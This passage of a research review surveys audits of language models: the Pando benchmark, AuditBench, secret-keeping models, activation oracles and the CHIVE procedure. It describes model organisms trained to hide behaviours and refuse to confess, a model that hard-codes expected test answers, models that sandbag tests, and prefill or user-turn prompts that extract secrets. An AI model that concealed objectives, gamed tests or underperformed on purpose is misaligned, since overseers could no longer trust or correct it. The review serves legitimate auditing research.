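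The last column helps explain this pattern. The imaginary auditor knows the verdict at any ending that one of her ten cases reached, and she guesses at the others. If the 16 endings of a depth-4 tree are equally likely, a new case has a (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52%, chance of reaching an ending that none of her ten cases reached. She gets half of those cases right by guessing and knows the verdict for the other 48%, so she is right about 74% of the time. She could gain several more percentage points by using the balance between yes and no answers, which GPT-5.1's instructions did not mention.

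Even a readout that identified every field and cutoff perfectly would therefore leave many errors at depth 4. RelP provides only scores for fields. It closed about half the gap between the baseline and the imaginary auditor at depth 2 and about a fifth at depth 4.

### Fewer or more queries

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3, 5, 20 and 50 known answers. With three answers, RelP led the baseline by 10.1 to 10.3 points in the no-explanation and unfaithful setups, roughly two to three times its lead with ten. With more answers, all the auditors improved and the gaps narrowed, but the methods ranked the same. In the car-buying models, RelP's lead in field F1 was also largest with three to five answers.

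A readout helps most when the auditor has few answers. Suppose the rule uses a single field. An irrelevant field with two values will match three random answers perfectly, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. An irrelevant numerical field will have a cutoff that fits all three answers three-quarters of the time. On average, more than four irrelevant fields will therefore fit as well as the real one after three answers, but only about 0.1 will after ten. A readout that singles out the right field saves the auditor from choosing among several candidates after three answers, but has little left to rule out after ten.

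How much RelP helps therefore depends heavily on how easily an auditor can query the model. It would help most if she has only a handful of recorded decisions and cannot obtain more. If she can query the model freely, additional answers may give her much of the same benefit.

### What knowing the form of the rule is worth

The tree-voting program, whose designers gave it the general form of the rule, generated 50,000 random trees at each of the four depths and kept those that matched all ten answers. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so about one tree in a thousand should match by chance, leaving around 200 of the 200,000 trees to vote.

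| | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree voting, accuracy | 77.1% (+2.1) | 76.3% (+3.3) | 78.5% (+3.5) |
| RelP, accuracy | 79.7% (+4.7) | 79.4% (+6.4) | 78.7% (+3.7) |
| Tree voting, field F1 | 68.0% | 66.6% | 70.7% |
| RelP, field F1 | 78.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% |

In the unfaithful setup, knowing the form of the rule improved predictions almost as much as RelP did. In the other two setups, it improved them about half as much. The program ignores explanations, so the differences in its scores must come from the particular trees and cases. The near-tie in the unfaithful setup may therefore be partly due to chance. Across all three setups, RelP's auditor was ahead by an average of two points.

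The program predicted better than its ability to name fields would suggest. Each surviving tree is a complete rule, with cutoffs and combinations of fields that match all ten answers. Letting the trees vote averages over the many rules that remain possible, whereas GPT-5.1 had to commit to one short rule. At depth 1, where the main difficulty is finding the cutoff, the program beat RelP's auditor, 97.3% to 96.6%, but RelP's auditor was ahead at every greater depth.

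A program could combine these strengths by giving more votes to trees whose fields have high RelP scores. The readout would then help choose the fields, and the voting would determine the cutoffs and combinations. Zhong and colleagues did not report testing this. Such a test would show whether RelP still helps an auditor who makes better use of the transcript.

An auditor of a real system will rarely know that its decisions follow a tree with at most four levels, but she may know that more debt should never improve a loan application, or that a policy sets a single limit for everyone. Such knowledge requires no access to the model, and Pando's results suggest that it can improve predictions by several points.

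### An automated search for a better auditor

To test whether poor use of the tools explained these results, Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to improve the auditor. It produced 78 versions in about 25.5 hours for roughly $600. Claude Code worked only with car-buying models trained without explanations. The researchers then tested its best version on the other scenarios and on models with unfaithful explanations.

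| Test models | RelP accuracy | Final version's accuracy | RelP field F1 | Final version's field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car buying | 80.7% | 82.7% (+2.0) | 80.1% | 85.0% (+4.9) |
| Other scenarios | 79.2% | 80.6% (+1.4) | 77.5% | 80.5% (+3.0) |
| Unfaithful explanations | 78.7% | 79.5% (+0.8) | 75.6% | 77.5% (+1.9) |

Accuracy improved by one or two points, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The final version also improved on scenarios it had not been tuned for, so the gains are unlikely to come only from fitting the development models.

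The search began with an auditor that combined a prefill with plain gradients. Replacing the gradients with RelP took five minutes and added 0.8 points. Most later improvements changed how GPT-5.1 used information it already had. The coding agent added the list of one-field rules, asked GPT-5.1 to check its rule against all ten answers, and showed it only the four highest-scoring fields for each case. The agent also tried and discarded more than 45 other ideas, including autoencoder features, the logit lens, attention weights and classifiers trained on activations.

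Many of these changes would also help an auditor without a readout, so the final version's lead over the original transcript baseline (8.3 points on car-buying models) overstates the value of the internals. Zhong and colleagues do not report a fair comparison, which would give the baseline the same instructions and a list of one-field rules derived from the answers alone.

During the search, noise could also easily be mistaken for improvement. When the coding agent tested versions on only four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another. The agent detected the problem and switched to a set of 40 models.

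In a post about the benchmark, a member of Zhong's team writes that the search did about as well as RelP alone, and takes this as mild evidence that real progress on Pando will require better methods rather than better prompts. The evidence does seem mild, because it comes from one search by one coding agent working within narrow limits. For example, the researchers rejected the agent's proposal to change the values of input fields and see how the model responded, because the benchmark does not allow new inputs.

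### Whether failure here sets a minimum for real audits

Zhong and colleagues argue more broadly that, because a real audit is harder than Pando, tools that fail in this simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real one. They write that the failure of most white-box methods "lower-bounds real-world difficulty". That conclusion follows only if the ways Pando is easier than a real audit outweigh the ways it is harder.

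The test task is clearly easier than a real audit in several ways. Each rule uses at most four of ten fields, the prompt states each field separately in a few words, and the model answers only yes or no. The researchers know the true rule, so they could check each tool and adjust how they presented its output. An auditor of a deployed loan model may have to consider thousands of possible influences, including some that she cannot name, such as the tone of a letter.

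But the auditor in Pando gets very few answers and does not choose the questions. Identifying one of N equally likely rules takes log₂ N bits, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit. The next table counts the ways to choose the fields and assign verdicts to the endings, leaving out cutoffs. It treats the endings as equally likely and includes only assignments where 40% to 60% of them are yes, as Pando's design requires.

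| Depth | Choices of fields | Choices of verdicts | Possible rules | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | 270 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 120 | 70 | 8,400 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 210 | 35,750 | about 7.5 million | 22.8 |

Ten answers provide at most ten bits of information. That could be enough to identify a rule at depth 2 but not at depth 3, and the baseline's accuracy falls from 83.9% to 64.5% between those depths. Identifying a rule at depth 4 takes about 23 bits, so even an auditor who reasoned perfectly would typically be left with about 7,000 possible rules. Some of them make similar predictions, so she can do better than guess, but the transcript doesn't contain enough information to identify the right one. Choosing the questions would make each answer more informative, but each would still provide at most one bit.

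Much of the difficulty at depth 4 therefore comes from the limit of ten queries, which most real auditors do not face. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, tested the loan model on 2,500 applications. Such a limit would be especially unusual for an auditor who has the model's weights, since she can usually run it as often as her computing time allows.

Pando also prevents human auditors from relying on common sense, as they normally would, because its rules are random. An auditor of a real lender's model can start with income and debt, which the model probably responds to, but a car-buying model in Pando may respond to the number of seats in white cars and the price of black ones. Random rules make Pando a cleaner test of the tools, but they also make the auditor's task harder than many real ones.

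The shortage of answers does not explain why most of the readouts failed. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but a readout can carry far more per query, and the weights contain the whole rule. Choosing four fields from ten takes only 7.7 bits. RelP supplied much of that information and raised field F1 by more than 22 points at depths 3 and 4. Plain gradients raised it by about 20 points at depth 3 and 14 at depth 4. The same information was available to the logit lens, the similarity readout, the autoencoder and circuit tracing, but their field F1 was 47% to 51% at depth 3 and 32% to 38% at depth 4, compared with 44.5% and 34.0% for the baseline. They may have improved F1 a little at depth 3, but the intervals of about six points either side are too wide to tell.

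These failures may still depend on how the researchers made the models, since the training method strongly affected how well the tools tested by Szablewski and colleagues worked. Pando's models are small, and fine-tuning made limited changes to just two sets of weights in each attention layer.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that Pando's training had also damaged the models. They examined 80 car-buying models trained without explanations. These models reached 85.7% of the original Gemma's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which a language model grades the answers. Their written reasoning on mathematics problems had also become easy to tell apart from the original's.

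Wang and colleagues then started again from the original Gemma and taught it the same 80 rules by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The new models kept more of their general abilities. The researchers ran nine interpretability tools on both sets of models, following Pando's procedure, and compared the change in each tool's accuracy with the change in the models' abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most, and the measures of general ability and naturalness explained an additional 25% of the variation in its improvement.

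This is good evidence that the logit lens's poor result in Pando is partly due to the training method. It is weaker evidence that the logit lens would help an auditor of an undamaged model, because a tool can improve and still fail to beat the transcript baseline. Better training may also strengthen that baseline. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Pando's original model gave no reason for its decision when asked, which made the audit less successful. If a retrained model explains its decisions more readily, an auditor without white-box access will learn more too.

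The training method can also make a tool look better than it is. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of tool that had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models, and found that none of them helped with behaviour that nobody had planted. A planted rule can therefore be easier or harder for a tool to detect than ordinary behaviour, and the rule's simplicity alone is not enough to predict which.

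The general claim that Pando sets a minimum difficulty for real audits therefore does not hold. An auditor with thousands of well-chosen queries and some knowledge of the subject could find a real model easier to predict than a depth-4 tree is from ten random answers. The narrower claim about tools holds in a weaker form. Even though the rule was known, the fields were clearly separated and researchers were trying to make the tools work, most readouts did not help the auditor identify what decided the answer. Such a failure does not prove that a tool will fail on a deployed model, but an auditor should want direct evidence from similar models before relying on the tool. One member of Zhong's team similarly recommends the benchmark as a sanity check for tools before they are used in a real audit.

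## Searching for a behaviour the model conceals

In Pando, the auditor could read every field of the input but had to work out which ones mattered, so a readout that merely listed them was of little use. Such a readout can be more useful to an auditor searching for a secret. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to play a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever stating it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from 300 example games. If a readout shows that "gold" is active while the model writes a hint, "gold" may be the secret word. Because the word isn't in the prompt, its presence is informative even if the auditor doesn't know how it affects the output.

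A concept can be active without being a secret. A hint about a yellow metal would probably make "gold" active in any language model, so it helps to compare the readout with one from the original model. The auditor must then recognise the right word in a list. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to expect (a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender), but one readout still sometimes misled the auditor by listing words for both genders. An auditor who doesn't know whether the secret is a word, a loyalty or a habit will have many more candidates to sort through.

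The secret also has to be active when the auditor takes a readout. When Cywiński and colleagues gave the models ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint, the models needed the secret to reply, and readouts from the logit lens and from autoencoders clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. When the researchers demanded the secret directly, the models usually refused. A model can refuse without using the secret, so the secret was active in only a fraction of these replies and the readouts helped less. An auditor should therefore take readouts while the model is doing a task that requires the secret.

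### The auditing game of 2025

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set the pattern for such tests in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue whatever the scoring systems used in its training would reward, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to find out what was wrong with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four succeeded. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, and Szablewski and colleagues say that inspecting active features revealed the objective.

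The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This is limited evidence for the value of the internals, because the training data alone might have revealed the objective. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also explain much of the result. In another game from 2025, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

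Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later studies used language models instead, which can start afresh each time and try many tools on many targets.

### Extracting a secret

Cywiński and colleagues' other highly effective black-box method, besides the prefill, was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Marks and colleagues had suggested that training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as the assistant, so it may reveal the secret when it writes as the user. Methods of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender.

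They did much worse on the hidden word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. When Cywiński and colleagues asked for the word in another language, the results improved notably. The poor result was therefore partly due to the prompts, which an auditor with black-box access could correct.

Among the white-box tools, the logit lens worked best for the word and the instruction, and an autoencoder worked best for gender. Lists of words generally helped more than descriptions of features. That makes sense when the secret is a word or close to one, but it might not hold for a secret that takes a sentence to express.

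Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in ordinary language, did better than these tools. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on the same three tasks, with 20 hidden-word models. On direct prompts, the oracle named the hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On the encoded instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It answered one question each time, while some earlier methods needed up to four steps. For each task, the researchers wrote two versions of the question and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts.

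The oracles also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. The exception must be the encoded instruction, where black-box methods exceeded 90%. On the hidden word, the black-box method had the model complete the user's message, apparently without the change of language that had improved Cywiński and colleagues' results. An oracle that picks the right word from the whole vocabulary 21% of the time is certainly detecting something, but this comparison doesn't rule out that prompting could have found the word more often.

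### AuditBench

In AuditBench, the auditor gets no such hint about what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, to play a fictional AI system with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only praise when it talks to researchers from Anthropic.

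They planted each behaviour in two ways, training models either on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had been observed. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method gave it examples of replies that revealed nothing. The stricter one, called KTO, also penalised replies that had revealed the behaviour. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession make 56 models.

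The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted its ten guesses. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each target model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user's turn or prefill, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
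| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User's turn, with a helper model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefill, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model plain text to continue, outside the chat format. In the versions that Sheshadri and colleagues call "scaffolded", a helper model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The large gap between the two versions of each tool shows that the agent had the right tools for questioning the model but used them badly.

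The value of the five white-box tools depended on how the model was trained. The next table shows the change in their average success rate compared with chat alone.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Milder | Under 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter (KTO) | −3.5 points |
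| Conversations | Stricter (KTO) | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so over all 56 models the gains and losses almost cancel. But the tools differed widely. Honesty steering, which alters the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, did badly enough to pull the average down, and the other four tools must have averaged 38% or 39%, about three points better than chat alone. Activation oracles and a form of steering derived from confessions were the best of these four. The logit lens and the autoencoder added little on any of the four types of model. Even in the most favourable group, honesty steering fell 11 points below chat alone and the other four tools must have averaged about 51%, while text completion with a helper reached 86.6%.

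That tool may have had a special advantage there, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will tend to reproduce such documents when it continues plain text. Few deployed models will have been trained on thousands of reports about their hidden faults. On models that were trained on conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

White-box tools did improve the results of some individual audits. One model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. With autoencoder features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with two of the black-box tools with a helper. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised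 only Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the user's turn produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

The regulation example comes from one of 12 models the researchers used to develop their tools. All 12 had the milder training against confession, and six are in the group in which white-box tools helped most. The tools may therefore work somewhat less well on new models of that type than the 46.9% suggests.

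### When the evidence does not reach the conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could do well when they judged its output directly but fail to improve the agent's guesses. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often neglect tools that work. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The helper version of text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours in the models trained on documents, but with the plain version the agent found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents that could prefill the model's reply often started it with words the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

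Agents also follow misleading output. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, and agents then investigated those faults and neglected more promising questions. Petri, an automated tool that tries out many scenarios on a model and summarises the conversations, had a similar effect. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found models that defer to users' mistakes more often (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17) but found models with strong views on animal welfare less often (37 of 64, compared with 60).

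The remaining explanation is that an agent can have the right evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. When one model could not solve a programming problem, it wrote code that returned the expected test answers and presented this as a solution. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the concealed behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. In Pando, GPT-5.1 likewise left horsepower out of its rule, although RelP had ranked it second.

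A more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that helper models may matter less as agents improve. Their results show only what Haiku 4.5 could do with the tools, and another auditor might find more with them.

An agent that misuses internal evidence may still write a convincing report. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using 60 passages from laws and policies on AI. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote a report on each passage and cited evidence for its findings. In some conditions, the evidence came from inside another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. This internal evidence included autoencoder labels and logit-lens words. In one condition, Yoo replaced it with evidence from a different passage without telling Qwen. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores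 are better except in the last column.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

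The auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, averaging 9.7 citations per report compared with 10.1. It cited nearly every autoencoder label it received, whether or not the label belonged to the passage. In 39 of the 60 cases with the wrong evidence, its report was still largely correct about the policy. The auditor warned that the evidence was weak in only three of those 39 reports. A reviewer who checked the conclusions and counted the citations would have found nothing wrong.

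The wrong evidence still lowered correctness in 54 of the 60 cases. Many reports still gave the right answer because the auditor could read it in the passage. A stronger auditor than Qwen 2.5 7B might have noticed that the evidence didn't match the passage. Because nothing was hidden, the experiment doesn't test whether internals can reveal something hidden. An auditor searching for a concealed behaviour has no such passage, so irrelevant evidence could do more harm and be harder to notice.

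Adding internal evidence to the notes raised usefulness slightly, from 4.68 to 4.92. Yoo is cautious about this gain because the reports with internal evidence drew on about 23 pieces of evidence, compared with about three for those based on the notes alone.

### Separating the tool from the prompting

A member of the Pando team objects that AuditBench lets the agent prompt the target too freely to tell from the score what a tool contributed. The regulation example illustrates this. The autoencoder features suggested a topic, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared, so the eight successes came from the features and the questions together. The score can also understate how informative a tool is when the agent reliably finds a behaviour by chatting, as it does with flattery. A readout that identified flattery perfectly would add almost nothing to the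 score.

Steering makes the distinction even less clear, because its output is another reply from the model. If a steered model confesses, a better prompt might have produced the same confession, which is the elicitation confounder that Zhong and colleagues describe.

A researcher who wants to know what the activations contain needs a different experiment, in which the agent can use the readout but cannot prompt the model.

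Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, included such a condition. They studied 33 model organisms built from seven models, and asked an agent running on GPT-5 to work out what each had learned in fine-tuning. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and computed, for each of the first five tokens,

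δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

One tool turned this average difference into a list of words. Another amplified the difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered 20 everyday prompts. The agent without the differences received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject of the training and 4 or more that it had found specific details.

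| What the agent had | Further prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that had the differences and sent no further prompts did twice as well as the agent that could send 50, so the internals clearly provided something that 50 prompts did not. In one case, the researchers used a model that had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When they added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's reply included a cosy cat coffee. The agent identified the preference for cats without asking the model anything.

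### Traces left by the training

The success is suspicious because the web text was unrelated to the behaviour. Information that a model uses only when needed should not be readable at the start of random passages. Minder and colleagues argue that the models had overfitted. If every training example concerns cake baking, the model can improve its predictions by keeping the idea of baking active all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations that lay along δ with the original model's values. This worsened predictions of the training data in all three fine-tuned models tested, and also improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them.

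Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of training in models that had been trained more broadly, for general chat. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces. One unrelated passage for every ten on the planted subject made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2. In some models the mixing also weakened the planted beliefs themselves, which partly explains why they were harder to detect.

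The secret-keeping models had the same problem at first. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the hidden-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. They report that this biased activation patterns towards the secrets and made the white-box tools unrealistically effective on the hidden word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-keeping data. Karvonen and colleagues used models trained on this mixture in the comparison that gave the 21% and 4% figures, so a simple, obvious trace is less likely to explain the oracle's success.

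It is harder to tell how much traces contributed to the gains in AuditBench. White-box tools helped only with models trained on documents, and Minder and colleagues found many of their traces in models of this type. But the tools did slightly more harm than good on models that had learned from the same documents and were trained more strictly not to confess. If traces alone explained the gains, the tools should still have helped somewhat with these models, unless the additional training hid the traces. Most of AuditBench's tools also read the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the original model's, which makes a constant trace harder to see.

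Mixing in unrelated data is an unreliable remedy. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. A tool may detect a behaviour more easily simply because the behaviour is stronger, so they adjusted the training until, with a few exceptions, each version of a model showed its behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made activation oracles clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, clearly more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four.

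Other choices had larger effects. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote part of the data from one model's original preference training so that the model learned the behaviour during that stage instead of in a separate one afterwards. Oracles identified the behaviour in these models only 10.8% of the time. The researchers also tried distillation, in which a clean model learns the behaviour by imitating the answers of a model that already has it. Averaged over all methods, oracles were right for 41.1% of the directly trained models and 16.3% of the distilled ones, although both kinds showed the behaviours about equally often. This may be because a distilled model learns from another model's normal-looking replies and never sees the odd style of text written to plant a behaviour. Shuffling the training data hardly changed the results, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be noise.

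No training method consistently made the models hardest to read. The strongest results generally depended on comparing the model with an earlier version of itself, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. The models had about a billion parameters and harmless habits, and larger models with more complicated secrets could behave differently.

Although traces make planted behaviour look too easy to find, crude training can have the opposite effect, as the logit lens's results in Pando suggested. Wang and colleagues similarly found, across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, that the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general abilities. How much it revealed had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

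Wang and colleagues then built models with a more realistic fault, a bias in medical decisions linked to a patient's sex, age or race. Minder and colleagues' method found almost no trace of the bias in versions trained without unrelated data. An agent audited 163 models from this collection, with prompting alone and with each of three white-box tools: autoencoder features, honesty steering and a refined version of the logit lens. All three tools improved its description of the racial bias, so white-box tools can help even where the simplest kind of trace is absent. For the age bias, however, honesty steering lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

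The models' written reasoning accounted for much of the difference in how easy they were to audit. Wang and colleagues had trained the models only to choose the biased answer, not how to explain it, yet some of them cited the patient's race, sex or age when asked to reason step by step. The more often a model did this, the better the agent did with prompting alone (a correlation of 0.79), and the less a white-box tool could add.

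## Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Unlike the planted behaviour in those audits, most odd behaviour in a deployed model has no known cause to check an explanation against. For example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min) while explaining a 50-line animation script. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt, although nobody had trained it to.

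An auditor can still test an explanation by checking what it predicts. If the names "max" and "min" caused Gemma's error, renaming them should remove it. When researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this standard counterfactual simulatability, meaning that a good explanation lets a person work out what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and the explanation is precise if it does. In one real example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find. Readers who used GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations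 to predict the models' answers to yes-or-no questions were right about 80% of the time, and the more plausible explanations were no more precise.

Chen and colleagues asked for predictions only after giving the explanation, so their score does not measure how much the explanation improves predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collects predictions both before and after the explanation.

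### How CHIVE finds a cause

The Gemma example comes from *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026. In it, Karvonen and colleagues introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure for finding such behaviours and their causes. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three of them natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail. CHIVE has four steps:

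1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. The main test used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes one yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. An agent running on Opus 4.6 edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments, including some meant to rule out rival causes.
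4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. The researchers keep investigations that average at least 8 over five judgements.

These are some of the experiments on randomNum:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
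| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |

The error depends mainly on the two names appearing together. Other names that suggest limits also cause it, but less often. The surrounding script has little effect. Gemma usually did the arithmetic correctly and then contradicted the result in its summary.

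Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured outcomes as the truth, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and false if it was at most 15. With 30 answers with the edit and 30 without, the measured difference has a standard error of up to 13 points, so excluding claims with changes between 15 and 50 points prevents most mislabelling. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each is a hypothesis that the agent thought worth testing.

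The 50-point requirement also makes the test favour frequent behaviour, although an auditor is often looking for something rare. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of answers, even an edit that eliminates it changes the rate by only 40 points and so cannot supply a true claim.

For Gemma, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims. The researchers removed claims that named a vague cause, relied on an edit that changed several things at once, or had results that did not recur when another agent repeated the edit. They also balanced the true and false claims, which left 1,294.

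### Three tools against the transcript

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a claim that included how often the behaviour normally occurred, and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had no tools. In each of the other conditions, it could call one tool up to five times. It could ask an activation oracle about a chosen stretch of the transcript, or choose up to 32 tokens and read, for each, either a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions or the 15 most active sparse-autoencoder features. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

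None of the tools helped. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors, and the table gives the AUROC for each on the same 1,294 claims:

| What the predictor received | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle added | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder added | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
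| Sparse autoencoder added | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did much worse with either autoencoder. For Opus, the researchers also varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. These results don't rule out a very small gain, but a useful one is unlikely.

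The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,497 claims. It also held on the full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma, and for Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched on. The reasoning raised the baseline to 0.87, so the researchers checked the 933 claims on which the baseline had been unsure. The baseline scored 0.78 on those, which left more room to improve, but the tools still added nothing. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the failure either. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the instructions by hand, trained further oracles for Qwen3-8B, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

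Asking the target for its reasons did no better. Five predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, were no more accurate when they read two Qwen models' own explanations of their behaviour than when they had only the transcript. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported that such explanations do help, but it studied classifications of tabular data, where the only possible causes are a few fields.

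### Causes and behaviours without the link

The tools nearly always described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit would change, but they almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues measured this for the natural-language autoencoder, on 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. A judge model checked the descriptions that Opus had requested and found an explicit causal statement for only three of the claims (0.6%). Including descriptions of every token in the transcript raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the low rate was not simply due to where Opus had looked.

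Weaker hints were common. The descriptions contained some support for the claim in 47% of the cases where the edit mattered and 30% of the cases where it did not. These hints were informative, but the transcript already supplied the same information. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

The descriptions changed the predictor's answers, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% where it did not. By these figures, overall accuracy was about two points lower than with the transcript alone.

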